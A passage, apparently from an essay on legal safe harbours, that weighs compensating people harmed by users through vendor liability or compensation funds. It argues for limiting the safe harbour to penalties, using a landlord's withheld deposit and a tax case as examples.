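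A full safe harbour for users who harm other people would require another way to compensate those people. Lawmakers could make the vendor liable in the user's place, or require vendors to contribute to a compensation fund. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for people hurt by defective products when nobody liable can pay, preferably without using public money.

Lawmakers could more safely limit the safe harbour to penalties. Many American states let a tenant claim two or three times the deposit if the landlord kept it in bad faith. A landlord who opened an official page before acting has strong evidence of good faith, and could be spared the penalty without leaving the tenant out of pocket. Owen would still have to pay Lena the $600, just as Olsen still had to pay his missing tax.
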